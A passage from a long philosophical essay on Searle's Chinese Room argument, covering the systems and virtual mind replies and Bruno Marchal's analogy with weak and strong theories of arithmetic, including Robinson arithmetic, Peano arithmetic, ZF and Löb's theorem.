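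Damper called the kidnapping story "wildly imaginative and totally implausible". He also thought the comparison with companies was misleading, because the law creates companies precisely so that they can own and do things in their own right. Both complaints are reasonable, but a principle about what no part of a person could ever do has to hold in implausible cases too. The argument doesn't need the comparison with companies either, since a glass of water is wet even though a hydrogen atom in it isn't.

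Searle's later gymnasium example doesn't need the Part-Of principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Churchlands had proposed replacing the single operator with many, all working at once like neurons, each doing a tiny share of the job. Searle responded by imagining a hall full of English speakers who do this work and produce perfect Chinese answers. None of them understands Chinese, and he found it obvious that the group as a whole doesn't either. Copeland thought the leap from part to whole was even more glaring here. The system is no longer inside anyone, so Searle can't say that it is part of a person who doesn't understand.

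The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had told nearly the same story in 1961. In "The Game", 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's protagonist concludes that even the most perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. He may be right, but the students' surprise shows only that no individual student knew what the group was doing.

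Without the Part-Of principle, Searle can't conclude from the operator's ignorance of Chinese that nothing there understands it. He can still conclude that running a program doesn't give understanding to whoever carries out its steps, since the man runs the program and doesn't understand Chinese. He can also argue from his axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, if he can support it without relying on the room, and he can still demand a positive reason to believe that the system understands.

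Searle might try to justify that step by appealing to consciousness. He identified genuine intentionality with conscious intentionality, and one might think the man would be aware of any conscious understanding in his head. But this assumes that everything conscious in one head belongs to one person. Cole and Block both denied this assumption for the man who memorised the rulebook, comparing him to someone with multiple personalities.

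### Who begs the question

Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question because it asserts without argument that the system must understand Chinese. Copeland agreed with him about that version of the reply. His own objection to Searle's argument was only that the operator's ignorance doesn't entail the system's ignorance, which leaves open whether the system understands. He thought that a program like SAM doesn't understand anything. Damper found the distinction less important than Copeland did. He argued that the systems reply already includes Copeland's point if we read it as saying that understanding *could* reside in the whole system.

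Searle's charge therefore works against the positive part of Block's reply but not the negative part. Offering the room's good answers as proof that it understands would beg the question, because Searle's purpose was to dispute that kind of proof. But Searle was arguing that no program could be enough for understanding, and a critic can show that his argument doesn't establish this without proving that some program could be.

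The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad is one of the few commentators who thought Searle had defeated the systems reply. In 1989 he wrote that Searle's argument looks valid and certainly works against this reply. In 2002, according to Damper, he called the version with the man outdoors "decisive" and accused Searle's critics of making an ad hoc claim just to save their theory. He said they first claimed that the room understands, then, when Searle removed the room, that a different arrangement of parts inside the man understands.

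Harnad has a point about the order of events, since nobody had independent evidence for an extra understander inside the man. But the critics' basic claim was always that the organised process understands, and memorising the rules moves that process inside the man without changing its steps. Harnad himself conceded that such speculations show that Searle's argument is not a proof, and Damper suspected that Searle's critics would happily agree.

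Harnad's confidence also makes more sense given his view that understanding is tied to conscious feeling and requires sensory connections to the world. If understanding has to feel like something, the fact that a man feels no understanding of Chinese is fairly strong evidence that there is none in him. Someone who thinks a system could understand without feeling anything has less reason to find the outdoor version decisive.

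### Is a possible understander enough?

The philosopher Michael Shaffer tried to strengthen the systems reply without asserting that the room understands. In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009), he divided Searle's argument into a description of the room and a conditional that if the situation described is possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. He thought the usual systems replies begged the question, and he challenged the conditional in a different way.

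Shaffer described a possible world, a complete way things might have been, that is just like ours except that, by a law of nature, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. He saw no contradiction in this. Liquidity emerges from molecules that are not themselves liquid, and meaning might emerge from symbols in a similar way. He took Searle's conditional to exclude every such world, so he thought the mere possibility of one was enough to refute the conditional, whether or not our world is like that.

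Donald Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had mistaken the modal scope of Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Shaffer took it to mean that syntax never brings meaning with it, when it means only that syntax doesn't always do so. Similarly, water is not sufficient for a seed to grow, and a watered seed that grew doesn't refute this. Searle needs only one possible case of syntax without meaning, and he can allow any number of cases in which syntax does bring meaning.

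Nute seems right about this, and the philosopher Shuyi Feng agreed in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument* (2020). But she argued that correcting Shaffer's reading doesn't show that Searle's premise is true, and that Nute gave no further argument for it. She also considered a stronger version of Shaffer's idea, on which it is possible that syntax *necessarily* brings meaning with it. In S5, a standard system of modal logic, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so if the stronger claim were true, syntax would be sufficient for meaning in every possible world and Searle would be wrong.

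But we can't establish this kind of possibility just by failing to notice a contradiction. Feng compared it to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, but because it is mathematical, it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. One of these options therefore contains a contradiction that nobody has found, and we couldn't show that the conjecture is possibly true without showing that it is true. Feng thought the same was true of the claim that syntax necessarily suffices for meaning, and concluded that neither Shaffer nor Nute had settled whether the argument has a gap.

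Even if Shaffer's world is possible, it gives little support to strong AI in Searle's sense, which says that thinking is nothing more than running the right program. In Shaffer's world, an extra law of nature has to connect the program with meaning. Nute's reading doesn't help Searle either, because it requires one possible case of syntax without meaning, and the Chinese Room is such a case only if nothing in it understands. Feng's reconstruction treats the operator's ignorance as the absence of meaning from the whole situation, and the negative part of the systems reply rejects that step.

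### Whether to trust our intuitions about the room

The room is persuasive largely because it seems absurd that a man and some paper could understand Chinese. Douglas Hofstadter, another cognitive scientist, objected in 1980 that Searle invites readers to identify with something inhuman while passing it off as human. To answer questions as a Chinese speaker does, the man would need speed and power far beyond any person's. Dennett, who developed the objection with Hofstadter in *The Mind's I* (1981), later called it the definitive refutation and complained that Searle had never adequately answered it.

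If one answer took a trillion simple steps, and the man did one step a second without stopping, he would need about 32,000 years to say whether the customer ate the hamburger. Readers instead picture a man with a thick phrasebook, see that he and the book understand nothing, and apply that verdict to a system that might be billions of times more complex.

The philosopher John Preston, who co-edited a collection of essays on the room, thought this complaint was a misunderstanding, because it doesn't matter in principle that nobody could work so fast or memorise so much. He is right about the operator. Thousands of years of matching shapes wouldn't teach the man what a hamburger is, and a supporter of strong AI can't say that the program works only when something fast runs it. But the objection is also about our ability to judge the whole system, and scale does matter for that. We have no experience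 of anything like this system, so we can't conclude that it obviously understands nothing.

Damper went further and doubted that Searle could know what it would be like to be the man with the whole program in his head. He compared this to Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat, which we can't answer by extrapolating from our own case. He also recalled learning multiplication tables by rote as a child and feeling that he gradually came to understand multiplication as he used them. If rote work can turn into understanding, perhaps Searle was too quick to assume that the man would never come to understand. Damper admitted that the cases differ, because a child has a teacher and knows what the exercise is for, while the man doesn't even know that he is answering questions.

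Damper also criticized Dennett, finding it unclear whether the definitive refutation was supposed to be that the man does understand Chinese, that some part of him does, or that no human being could do what Searle describes. The first claim is hard to believe, because the man can't pick out the Chinese word for hamburger. The third doesn't show that anything in the room understands.

David Cole gives a clearer reason for caution. He imagines that his neurons are conscious and can't believe that together they produce an English speaker. Even if they thought only in Chinese, that wouldn't show that they fail to produce Cole, who understands English. Cole concluded that we shouldn't trust the intuitions of whatever implements a system.

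Looking inside a machine is also an unreliable way to tell whether it understands. Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor who walked inside would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that a visitor to an enlarged brain would do no better. He would see squirts of neurotransmitter and no sign of understanding, even if the brain's owner were reading a story about a hamburger.

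Still, the neuron example undermines only one kind of evidence against the room, and it gives no evidence that the room understands. We know that Cole's neurons together produce an English speaker because we already knew that Cole speaks English. Anyone who doubted this could ask him. We could also ask the room, in Chinese, whether it understands Chinese. As Copeland noted, it would say yes, but the dispute is about whether to believe that answer.

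## The virtual mind reply: the beliefs belong to the person being emulated

Searle infers that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. Rejecting this inference leaves open who, if anyone, does understand it. Supporters of the systems reply attribute the understanding to the man, rulebook and paper taken together. Supporters of the virtual mind reply think that running the program may create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the physical system. If so, this new mind understands Chinese and holds the beliefs expressed in the Chinese answers.

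The word "virtual" comes from computing, where it describes things that exist because a program is running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with video game characters. One character may be clever and understand Chinese, while another in the same game is stupid and speaks only English. The console produces both characters, but neither description fits the console itself. The example explains the idea but doesn't support it, since hardly anyone thinks ordinary game characters really understand anything.

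On this view, Searle attacked a badly worded claim. He asked whether the computer understands, and put himself in the computer's place to find out. Supporters think he should have asked whether running the program creates understanding, regardless of who has it. That understanding would have to belong to someone, usually described by supporters as a person whose memories and opinions come from the program and its database.

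### Jekyll, Hyde and the demon

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, gave one of the earliest versions of this reply. He used the name Mr Hyde for the man who has memorised the rulebook and Dr Jekyll for the process the man carries out. He expected everyone to agree that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but contended that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met".

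In Stevenson's story, Jekyll and Hyde take turns with one body, much as two programs take turns with one processor. McCarthy pointed out that Searle's man instead interprets a program that specifies the other character, carrying out its instructions one at a time. If Hyde interpreted Jekyll this way, Jekyll would stop whenever Hyde did, even in the middle of a sentence. Jekyll would depend completely on Hyde, but Jekyll's beliefs still wouldn't be Hyde's, just as a patient who needs a nurse to pump every breath can disagree with the nurse about politics.

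McCarthy didn't list his other conditions, but he did say he would attribute beliefs to a machine only if that was the best way to express what someone knows about it. A thermostat can qualify. If a child holds a candle under one and it turns off the furnace, an adult can usefully explain that the candle fooled the thermostat into thinking the room was too hot. This standard also makes it easy to distinguish Jekyll from Hyde. Attributing to Jekyll the belief that the customer didn't eat his hamburger lets us predict the Chinese answers, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet, while attributing it to Hyde would lead us to wrongly expect him to tell us about the customer in English. Searle would object that a convenient way of talking about thermostats doesn't give them beliefs, so McCarthy's standard helps only if usefulness is enough for belief.

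Two other commentaries of the time, one by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and one by Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested the same reply. The philosopher Tim Maudlin cited both in his 1989 paper "Computation and Consciousness". The paper describes a computer made of water buckets and argues mainly against the claim that such a machine could be conscious. But Maudlin thought Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or separate minds existing in one body at the same time.

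John Haugeland argued in 2002 that Searle's man consciously carries out, in his own mind, the operations that are enough, according to a theory, to produce another mind. The theory doesn't imply that he will share that other mind's understanding, so his failure to understand Chinese is not evidence against it. Chalmers similarly called the operator a "demon" who only helps carry out the causal process. He suggested regarding the room as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space", because the organisation that gives rise to the Chinese speaker's experiences is quite distinct from the one that gives rise to the operator's.

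Haugeland had also posed Searle a thought experiment about a different demon. A woman's neurons can no longer pass chemical signals to one another, so a tiny, extremely fast demon in her brain stands in for the chemicals. Whenever a neuron would have released some, he tickles the next neuron to the same effect, and her brain carries on as if it were healthy. Haugeland asked whether she still thinks. Searle answered that her neurons still had the right causal powers and only needed some help from the demon.

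In their reflections on Searle's paper, Hofstadter and Dennett argued that he had accepted the systems reply himself, because he listened to the woman and ignored the demon. They imagined enlarging her brain to the size of the Earth, so that a human-sized demon could do the work at human speed, and asked whom Searle would listen to now.

Searle can consistently treat the woman and the room differently, because she has neurons and the room has paper. But his distinction then depends entirely on the neurons. He accepts that the woman can understand even though the demon keeping her brain working doesn't, so he can't conclude that nobody understands just because whoever carries out the steps doesn't.

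### Breakfast, height and Mao

David Cole developed the reply most fully, in papers of 1991 and 1994. He thought Searle had said too little about the conversation in the room. Schank's program could answer only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant, all in the third person. Anyone who had read the story could answer that the customer did not eat his hamburger. But Searle meant his conclusion to cover programs that could pass an unrestricted Turing test, and in unrestricted conversation people ask each other about themselves. Cole's examples include "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?"

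Suppose the operator is an Englishman, 185 centimetres tall, who had toast this morning and has no opinion about Mao. Suppose also that the emulated Chinese speaker is a woman, as Hofstadter and Dennett suggested, to keep the two apart. When someone outside asks in Chinese about breakfast, the man follows the rulebook and produces symbols that mean "rice porridge with pickled vegetables". When the questions are about height and Mao, the answers are that she is 160 centimetres tall, and that she admired Mao as a girl but changed her mind when she read about the famine.

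None of this is true of the operator or comes from him. A different operator, who had eggs for breakfast and admires Mao, would give the same answers. Cole concluded that the operator's beliefs, desires and memories don't affect what the room produces, though his industriousness does.

Hofstadter and Dennett describe a teacher in China who forms every thought in English and then applies rules that turn it into movements of his mouth. His pupils hear good Chinese, but the sounds mean nothing to him. Hofstadter and Dennett doubted that anyone could speak a language this way. If someone could, the opinions would be the teacher's own, since a change of mind about Mao would change what the pupils heard. Searle's operator, by contrast, could change his mind about Mao without changing any of the Chinese answers.

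Cole's reasoning comes to this:

1. If running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person's beliefs and memories come from the program and its database.
2. The operator's beliefs and memories come from his own life, and they don't affect the Chinese answers.
3. So if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person is not the operator.

The conclusion is conditional, so it doesn't imply that anyone in the room understands Chinese. The narrator of *Robinson Crusoe* says he was born in York in 1632. The typesetter who set that sentence wasn't making a claim about his own birth, but it doesn't follow that someone else was born in York and believes it. Unlike a novel, a program that passes the Turing test can answer questions its author never considered. That gives us more reason to believe in the Chinese woman than in Crusoe, but it doesn't prove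 that she exists.

If she does exist, most of what she believes about herself is false. Nobody in the room ate porridge, and she can't be 160 centimetres tall because she has no body. A supporter of the virtual mind reply has to accept that such a program would create a person who is this mistaken. This is not absurd, since people can have false memories. The programmers could also avoid it by giving her the belief that she is a program.

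Still, the conditional is enough to undermine Searle's use of the operator's report as evidence. The operator will report that he doesn't understand Chinese if no one in the room understands it, but he will also report this if the woman exists and understands every word, because she is someone else. His report therefore isn't evidence for either possibility.

*Searle's Inside Man*, by the pseudonymous blogger zinbiel, illustrates this with a room that has separate slots for English and Chinese. After a long exchange in Chinese about burgers, someone posts "Do you know what we've been discussing?" through the English slot. The operator writes back to ask whether they were discussing anything, and guesses that the symbols were Chinese. When someone posts the same question in Chinese, the reply means "Of course I know." The operator produces the English answer with his own brain, without opening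 the rulebook. zinbiel concludes that Searle used one cognitive system as a proxy for another, and that a more sensible operator would admit he can't tell and suggest asking the room. But the dispute is about whether to believe the room's answer.

### A second program, in Korean

Cole also argued that the understander can't be the whole system. Suppose the rulebook contains a second program, which the same man runs in the same room to answer questions in Korean. Its answers are those of a retired fisherman from Busan, who has his own memories and opinions and says he knows no Chinese. The woman, asked in Chinese whether she knows Korean, says she doesn't.

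If these answers express real understanding, someone understands Chinese but not Korean, and someone understands Korean but not Chinese. One person can't both understand Korean and fail to understand it, so the woman and the fisherman are two people. The operator can't be either of them, because he understands neither language. The whole system can't be either of them, because it is related to both in the same way and can't be identical with two different people.

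The argument is more convincing about knowledge of a language than about opinions. People often hold beliefs that conflict. Someone can believe that he will be home by six and also that his train arrives at half past six, until he considers the two together. A contradiction between the woman's views and the fisherman's therefore wouldn't be enough to show that there are two believers. Better evidence is that each has a coherent set of memories, and that neither can draw on the other's even when asked directly.

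Even this evidence is not conclusive, because one person might be pretending to be two. Someone who knows both languages could write letters as the woman and as the fisherman, and deny in each language that he knows the other. To rule this out, we would need to know how the program produces its answers, especially whether it models one performer behind both parts. A chatbot that plays several characters raises the same problem.

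A supporter of the systems reply can also answer that the system might understand Korean through one part and lack that understanding elsewhere. A company can similarly be said to know Korean because of its Seoul office, even if nobody at its headquarters speaks it. We could then identify the fisherman with the part of the system that handles Korean, which is the Korean rules and records together with whatever the man does when he uses them.

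Cole took his argument to show that minds and persons are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them. Suppose the staff copy the Korean rules and records onto new paper, burn the originals and hire a different operator. The next answers still refer to yesterday's conversation, so the fisherman seems to have survived although everything physical has changed. A supporter of the systems reply can say that the system has survived too, just as a company survives a change of staff and offices. The two sides then agree that what survives isn't the operator, and disagree mainly about whether to call it a system or a person.

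William Rapaport commented on Cole's argument at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. In *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons* (1990), he was broadly sympathetic to it, as one would expect, since he thinks syntax can be enough for understanding.

### Two people in one head

If the man memorises both programs, the woman and the fisherman must both be in his head. In the version with only Chinese, Cole and Block's comparison with multiple personality already implies two people there, an English speaker who knows no Chinese and a Chinese speaker who knows no English. The English speaker doesn't understand the Chinese answers, but this wouldn't show that nobody in that head does. The English speaker also doesn't become the whole system just because everything now happens inside his head.

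The comparison with multiple personalities doesn't show that following a program could add a mind to a head. A single brain produces all the personalities, and none of them has to work out another's thoughts from written rules. Searle could therefore accept that there are two minds there and still deny that the man's rule-following could produce a second mind.

### Einstein's book

In Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", published in *The Mind's I*, a book encodes Einstein's brain, and a reader who works through it can get the replies Einstein would have given. In their reflections on Searle, Hofstadter and Dennett placed this story and the Chinese Room in one family of thought experiments, which differ in what the emulation is made of, how closely it follows the brain, how large it is, and who or what carries out the steps and how fast. Searle's room works with concepts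 and ideas, whereas Einstein's book works with neurons. It is unclear whether Searle's rulebook emulates any believer, but the book is certainly based on one, Einstein, and we know a good deal about what he believed.

Einstein doubted that chance is a basic feature of nature. Suppose the book's reader is a physicist who is certain that it is. She asks the book about this, does the calculations and writes down an answer that begins "I am not convinced". "I" can't refer to her, since she is convinced, and it can hardly refer to the book, which does nothing when it is closed.

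On the virtual mind view, the one talking is Einstein, or at least someone with Einstein's memories and convictions, who thinks for as long as the reader keeps working. When Searle's room answers that blue is "my favourite colour", "my" on this view refers to the emulated speaker, if there is one. Bruno Marchal later used the Einstein example when he accused Searle of confusing the emulator with the emulated.

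The reader and the Einstein in the book also have different histories. If the reader stops for lunch halfway through a sentence, the break won't change the numbers or the rest of the sentence. She will remember the lunch, but the Einstein in the book will have no memory of the break because no step of the calculation took place during it.

Someone who agrees with Searle can say that nobody is talking, and that the reader has used the book to work out what Einstein would have said, much as a forecaster uses a model to work out where it will rain. The story doesn't refute this, but it makes it hard to argue that either the reader shares the beliefs she writes down or her disagreement shows that nobody holds them.

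### Disembodied understanding and extra minds

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objected in a 2002 paper that the virtual mind is too implausible. He imagined the Chinese gymnasium enlarged to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found it very hard to believe that carrying out the algorithm brings with it "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that has no effect on the consciousness of the people doing the work. Penrose also had a separate reason to doubt that computation can explain consciousness, based on Kurt Gödel's proof that formal systems have certain limits.

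"Disembodied" is not quite fair, because the supposed mind depends on physical things, such as people, paper and ink, and stops if they stop. The other half of Penrose's complaint is harder to dismiss. When a man has memorised the whole program, all the steps pass through his consciousness, and it is strange to suppose that they make up someone else's thoughts without his noticing. But each step looks to him like a comparison of two shapes. We would expect him to notice the other person's thoughts only if he could tell what the shapes meant. Supporters of the virtual mind reply agree that he can't, so they would predict that he notices nothing, strange as that is.

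Stevan Harnad defended Searle against the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Don Perlis in a 1992 "Virtual Symposium on Virtual Minds". He scorned what the encyclopedia calls "heroic resorts to metaphysics". He later charged that Searle's critics invent an extra understander to save their theory, and that charge applies here too. It is more pressing in the Korean example, since every new program of the right kind would add another person.

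As with the systems reply, though, the extra mind follows from the original theory. If running the right program is enough to create a mind, then a man who runs one creates a mind in addition to his own. Harnad may still find this incredible, but he has to argue that such minds are impossible or unlikely, not just object to how many there would be.

### Kaernbach's experiment

In a study published in 2005, Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply on real people. He gave participants the rules of a finite algebraic field, a small number system in which adding or multiplying any two members gives another member. For example, the numbers 0 to 4 form such a system if counting wraps around as on a clock face, so that 3 plus 4 makes 2. If the letters A to E stand for those numbers, this sum becomes the rule that D and E give C, which a person can learn without knowing that it has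 anything to do with arithmetic.

Kaernbach's participants worked with letters in this way, first looking up the answers in a table and later memorising the rules, like Searle's man when he leaves the room. They mastered the system but did not report any knowledge of what the letters meant. Kaernbach then compared their pattern of reaction times with that of a control group who had been told what the letters meant. If something in the uninformed participants was treating the letters as numbers without their knowing it, that might have affected which problems they answered faster.

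The two patterns were quite similar. Kaernbach attributed this to memory load and to priming, in which an earlier item prepares a person to give a particular response. Both can affect someone who is only matching letters. He found no sign of hidden knowledge of what the letters meant, and concluded that the results were consistent with Searle's argument.

Reaction times are a better test than asking the operator, because they may reveal something about the process that he can't report. But few supporters of the virtual mind reply would expect a table of letter sums to create a mind. They make that claim only for programs that can hold a conversation and have the memories and beliefs this requires. Kaernbach was also looking for unreported knowledge in the participants, whereas Cole argues that any understanding the program creates would belong to someone else. Both Searle and Cole would therefore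 have predicted Kaernbach's negative result.

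## The argument from arithmetic: a theory can run a stronger one without proving its theorems

The virtual mind reply separates the man in the room from the person he may be emulating. The Belgian logician Bruno Marchal argued that mathematical logic has exact examples of this separation. A weak theory of arithmetic can go through a much stronger theory's reasoning step by step and still be unable to prove what the stronger theory proves. Marchal thought Searle had overlooked this, and called the mistake "Searle's error".

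### Marchal's charge

Marchal made the charge in posts to an online discussion group, the Everything List, in January 2007 and August 2012. He started from the fact that all universal machines, meaning machines that can run any program, can compute the same things. Given enough time and memory, an old desktop computer can run anything a supercomputer can. But proving, believing and knowing depend on who is doing them, so two machines can emulate each other perfectly while one proves or believes things that the other doesn't.

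Marchal thought Searle confused the emulated Chinese speaker's "genuine personal understanding" with the operator's lack of it. Marchal pointed out that he could converse with Einstein by working through a book that encodes Einstein's brain, but that doing so wouldn't turn him into Einstein. He usually stopped there, because he thought Hofstadter and Dennett had answered Searle well enough. His own contribution was to compare the operator with a formal theory.

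Searle would accept part of this, since he insisted that the operator gains no understanding or beliefs from the program. He didn't make the mistake of crediting the emulator with the beliefs of the believer it emulates. Someone who made it would decide that the operator must know what happened to the hamburger because his answers are so good. Marchal accused Searle of the reverse mistake, concluding that the emulated speaker is ignorant because the operator is. Both mistakes have counterparts in arithmetic, where we can prove that they are mistakes.

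### Robinson arithmetic

A formal theory consists of some axioms and the rules of logic. The theory proves a sentence if the sentence follows from the axioms by those rules. Robinson arithmetic, or RA, is a very simple theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which Raphael Robinson set out in 1950. It uses the letter S for "the successor of", meaning the next number, so S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. It has seven axioms, which hold for all x and y:

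1. Sx is never 0.
2. If Sx = Sy, then x = y.
3. Every number is either 0 or the successor of some number.
4. x + 0 = x
5. x + Sy = S(x + y)
6. x × 0 = 0
7. x × Sy = (x × y) + x

These axioms are enough to prove any particular sum. To prove that 0 + 2 = 2, we write 2 as SS0 and use axiom 5 twice, which turns 0 + SS0 into SS(0 + 0). Axiom 4 then turns 0 + 0 into 0, leaving SS0. RA proves that 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 in the same way, but it can't prove the general sentence "0 + x = x for every x".

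To show that a sentence doesn't follow from some axioms, it is enough to describe a structure in which the axioms are true and the sentence is false. Take the ordinary numbers and add two extra elements, a and b, each of which is its own successor. Let a + n = a and b + n = b for every ordinary number n. For every x, ordinary or not, let x + a = b and x + b = a. Axiom 5 still holds. For example, x + Sa is the same as x + a, which is b, and S(x + a) is Sb, which is also b. Multiplication can be made to work as well:

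- x × 0 = 0 for every x.
- If n is an ordinary number other than 0, a × n = b and b × n = a.
- x × a = a, except that a × a = b.
- x × b = b, except that b × b = a.

All seven axioms are now true in this structure, but 0 + a = b. Since b is not a, the general sentence is false here, so RA can't prove it.

One extra element would not have been enough. nLab's *Robinson arithmetic* describes a structure with a single extra number, ∞, which is its own successor. There 0 + ∞ = ∞, so the general sentence stays true. But the structure does show that RA can't prove that no number is its own successor.

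RA can, though, compute anything that any computer can. The Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, proves that a function is representable in RA if and only if it is computable. This means that if a program returns the number m when given the number n, RA can prove that m is the result and that it is the only one. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, by the logician Richard Kimberly Heck, has consecutive sections titled "Robinson Arithmetic is Weak" and "Robinson Arithmetic is Strong".

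### A proof that RA can check but not use

Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds the principle of induction to RA. Suppose 0 has some property that we can express in the language of arithmetic, and that whenever a number has the property, its successor has it too. Induction lets us conclude that every number has it.

With this principle, there is a short proof of the sentence that RA could not prove, that 0 + x = x for every x. Axiom 4 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the equation holds for 0. If 0 + x = x, then by axiom 5, 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx, so it holds for the next number. By induction, it holds for every x.

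RA can't prove that 0 + x = x for every x, but it can prove that PA proves this. Kurt Gödel found a way to assign a number to every sentence and every proof, and a program can check whether a given number codes a correct PA proof of a given sentence. Let p be the number of the proof we have just gone through. Since RA can reproduce any calculation, it can prove that the check on p succeeds, and therefore that PA proves the sentence.

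Marchal joked that when PA uses induction, RA might say "huh" and apply the axiom for the sake of the emulation, "without any inner conviction". RA can prove that a step is correct by PA's rules, though RA doesn't have the rule itself.

No theory could be universal for proof as RA is universal for computing. Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, derives this from the universality of computing. Suppose a theory could correctly prove, for every program, whether the program returns an answer for every number. By searching through the theory's proofs, we could list all the programs that always answer, as P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub> and so on. We could then write a new program that takes a number n, runs P<sub>n</sub> on n and adds 1 to the result. The new program always answers, so it must be on the list, say as P<sub>k</sub>. But given the number k,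 it returns one more than P<sub>k</sub> returns for k, so its answer would have to be one more than itself. That is impossible, so there is no such theory. Any correct theory leaves some of these questions open, and a stronger one may settle some of them.

### ZF, PA and Gödel's second theorem

Marchal's main example in 2007 used a much stronger theory, Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), in which mathematicians can carry out most of their work. When the whole numbers are defined as particular sets, ZF proves everything that PA proves about numbers. It also proves that PA is consistent, meaning that PA never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. To do this, ZF can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, then prove that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of logic lead from truths only to truths. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA doesn't prove it.

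Proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express its own consistency as a sentence about numbers: no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. Logicians write this sentence as Con(PA). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) implies that PA can't prove Con(PA) unless PA is inconsistent, in which case it proves every sentence in its language.

PA can, however, prove that ZF proves Con(PA). The philosopher Peter Koellner notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) that PA proves every true sentence of the simplest existential kind, which claims that some number has a property that a program can check. "ZF proves Con(PA)" is such a sentence. It claims that some number codes a correct ZF proof of Con(PA), and such a number exists.

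Marchal compared Peano arithmetic (PA) with the man in the room, who can "talk" Chinese without understanding it. PA can run ZF set theory's proof that PA is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem PA can't prove this itself. It would be a mistake to infer that PA can prove the result because it can run the proof, or that ZF can't prove it because PA can't. Marchal thought Searle had made the second mistake.

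In 2012 he gave a version with weaker theories. PA proves that RA is consistent, and RA proves that PA proves this, but RA can't prove its own consistency. This is correct, but the last claim needs a separate argument, because the usual proof of Gödel's second theorem requires a theory to prove general facts about its own proofs, such as that whenever it proves both "if A, then B" and A, it also proves B. PA can do this using induction, which RA lacks. A. Bezboruah and John Shepherdson gave an argument for RA in *Gödel's Second incompleteness theorem for Q* (1976), where Q is logicians' usual name for RA. They also recalled that a theory can sometimes prove a sentence that expresses its consistency in an unusual way, so the theorem depends on how we write that sentence.

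The table sets out the examples, assuming that all three theories are consistent.

| Sentence | Does RA prove it? | Does PA prove it? | Does ZF prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + x = x for every x | No | Yes | Yes |
| PA proves that 0 + x = x for every x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RA is consistent | No | Yes | Yes |
| PA is consistent | No | No | Yes |
| ZF proves that PA is consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
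| ZF is consistent | No | No | No |

A theory weaker than ZF can still prove more than PA. Koellner describes a series of theories that begins with PA and continues with second-order arithmetic, third-order arithmetic and so on. Each proves the consistency of the one before but not its own.

### What would carry a theorem across

PA proves "ZF proves Con(PA)". To derive Con(PA) from this, PA would also need to prove "if ZF proves Con(PA), then Con(PA)". This is an instance of a reflection principle, which expresses trust in a theory by stating that if the theory proves a sentence, that sentence is true. PA can't prove this instance, because it would then also prove Con(PA). Marchal described this as PA having no reason to trust ZF.

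If we added the reflection principle to PA as a new axiom, the resulting theory would prove Con(PA), but it would no longer be PA.

The man in the room lacks understanding as well as trust. PA can express Con(PA), so its position is like that of a chess expert who understands the program's move but has no reason to think it is good. ZF also proves that some infinite sets are larger than others, which PA cannot express. The man's position is closer to this second case, because he wouldn't know what to believe even if he trusted the rulebook completely. If someone assured him that every string he handed out was true, he would know that "squoggle squoggle" was true without knowing that a customer had left without eating.

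PA can't even prove a general reflection principle for itself. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any sentence s, PA proves "if PA proves s, then s" only if PA also proves s. Marchal explains the proof with a story based on Raymond Smullyan's logic puzzles. A teacher tells a worried student that if the student ever believes he will pass his exams, he will pass. The student trusts his teacher but still doesn't believe he will pass. He visits an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A native priestess tells him that if he ever believes she is a knight, he will pass.

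The student reasons as follows. Suppose I come to believe that she is a knight. I will then believe what she told me, and I will also know that I believe she is a knight, so I will conclude that I will pass. According to my teacher, if I believe I will pass, I will. So if I ever believe she is a knight, I will pass, which is what she said. She told the truth, so she is a knight. Having worked this out, the student believes she is a knight, and therefore believes he will pass.

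To turn the story into a proof, we replace "the student believes" with "PA proves", and "I will pass" with any sentence s. The teacher's advice becomes "if PA proves s, then s". We replace the priestess with a sentence k that PA proves to be equivalent to "if PA proves k, then s". Gödel's technique for constructing self-referential sentences provides such a k for every s, so the proof doesn't need the island. The student's reasoning then becomes a PA proof of s.

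Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when s is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "PA does not prove 0 = 1" is equivalent to "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If PA proved this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem also limits what PA can prove about ZF's reliability. PA can prove that ZF proves everything PA does. So if PA proved "if ZF proves s, then s", it would also prove "if PA proves s, then s", and by Löb's theorem it would prove s. PA can therefore prove that ZF is reliable about s only if PA can prove s without relying on ZF.

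### Borrowing without full trust

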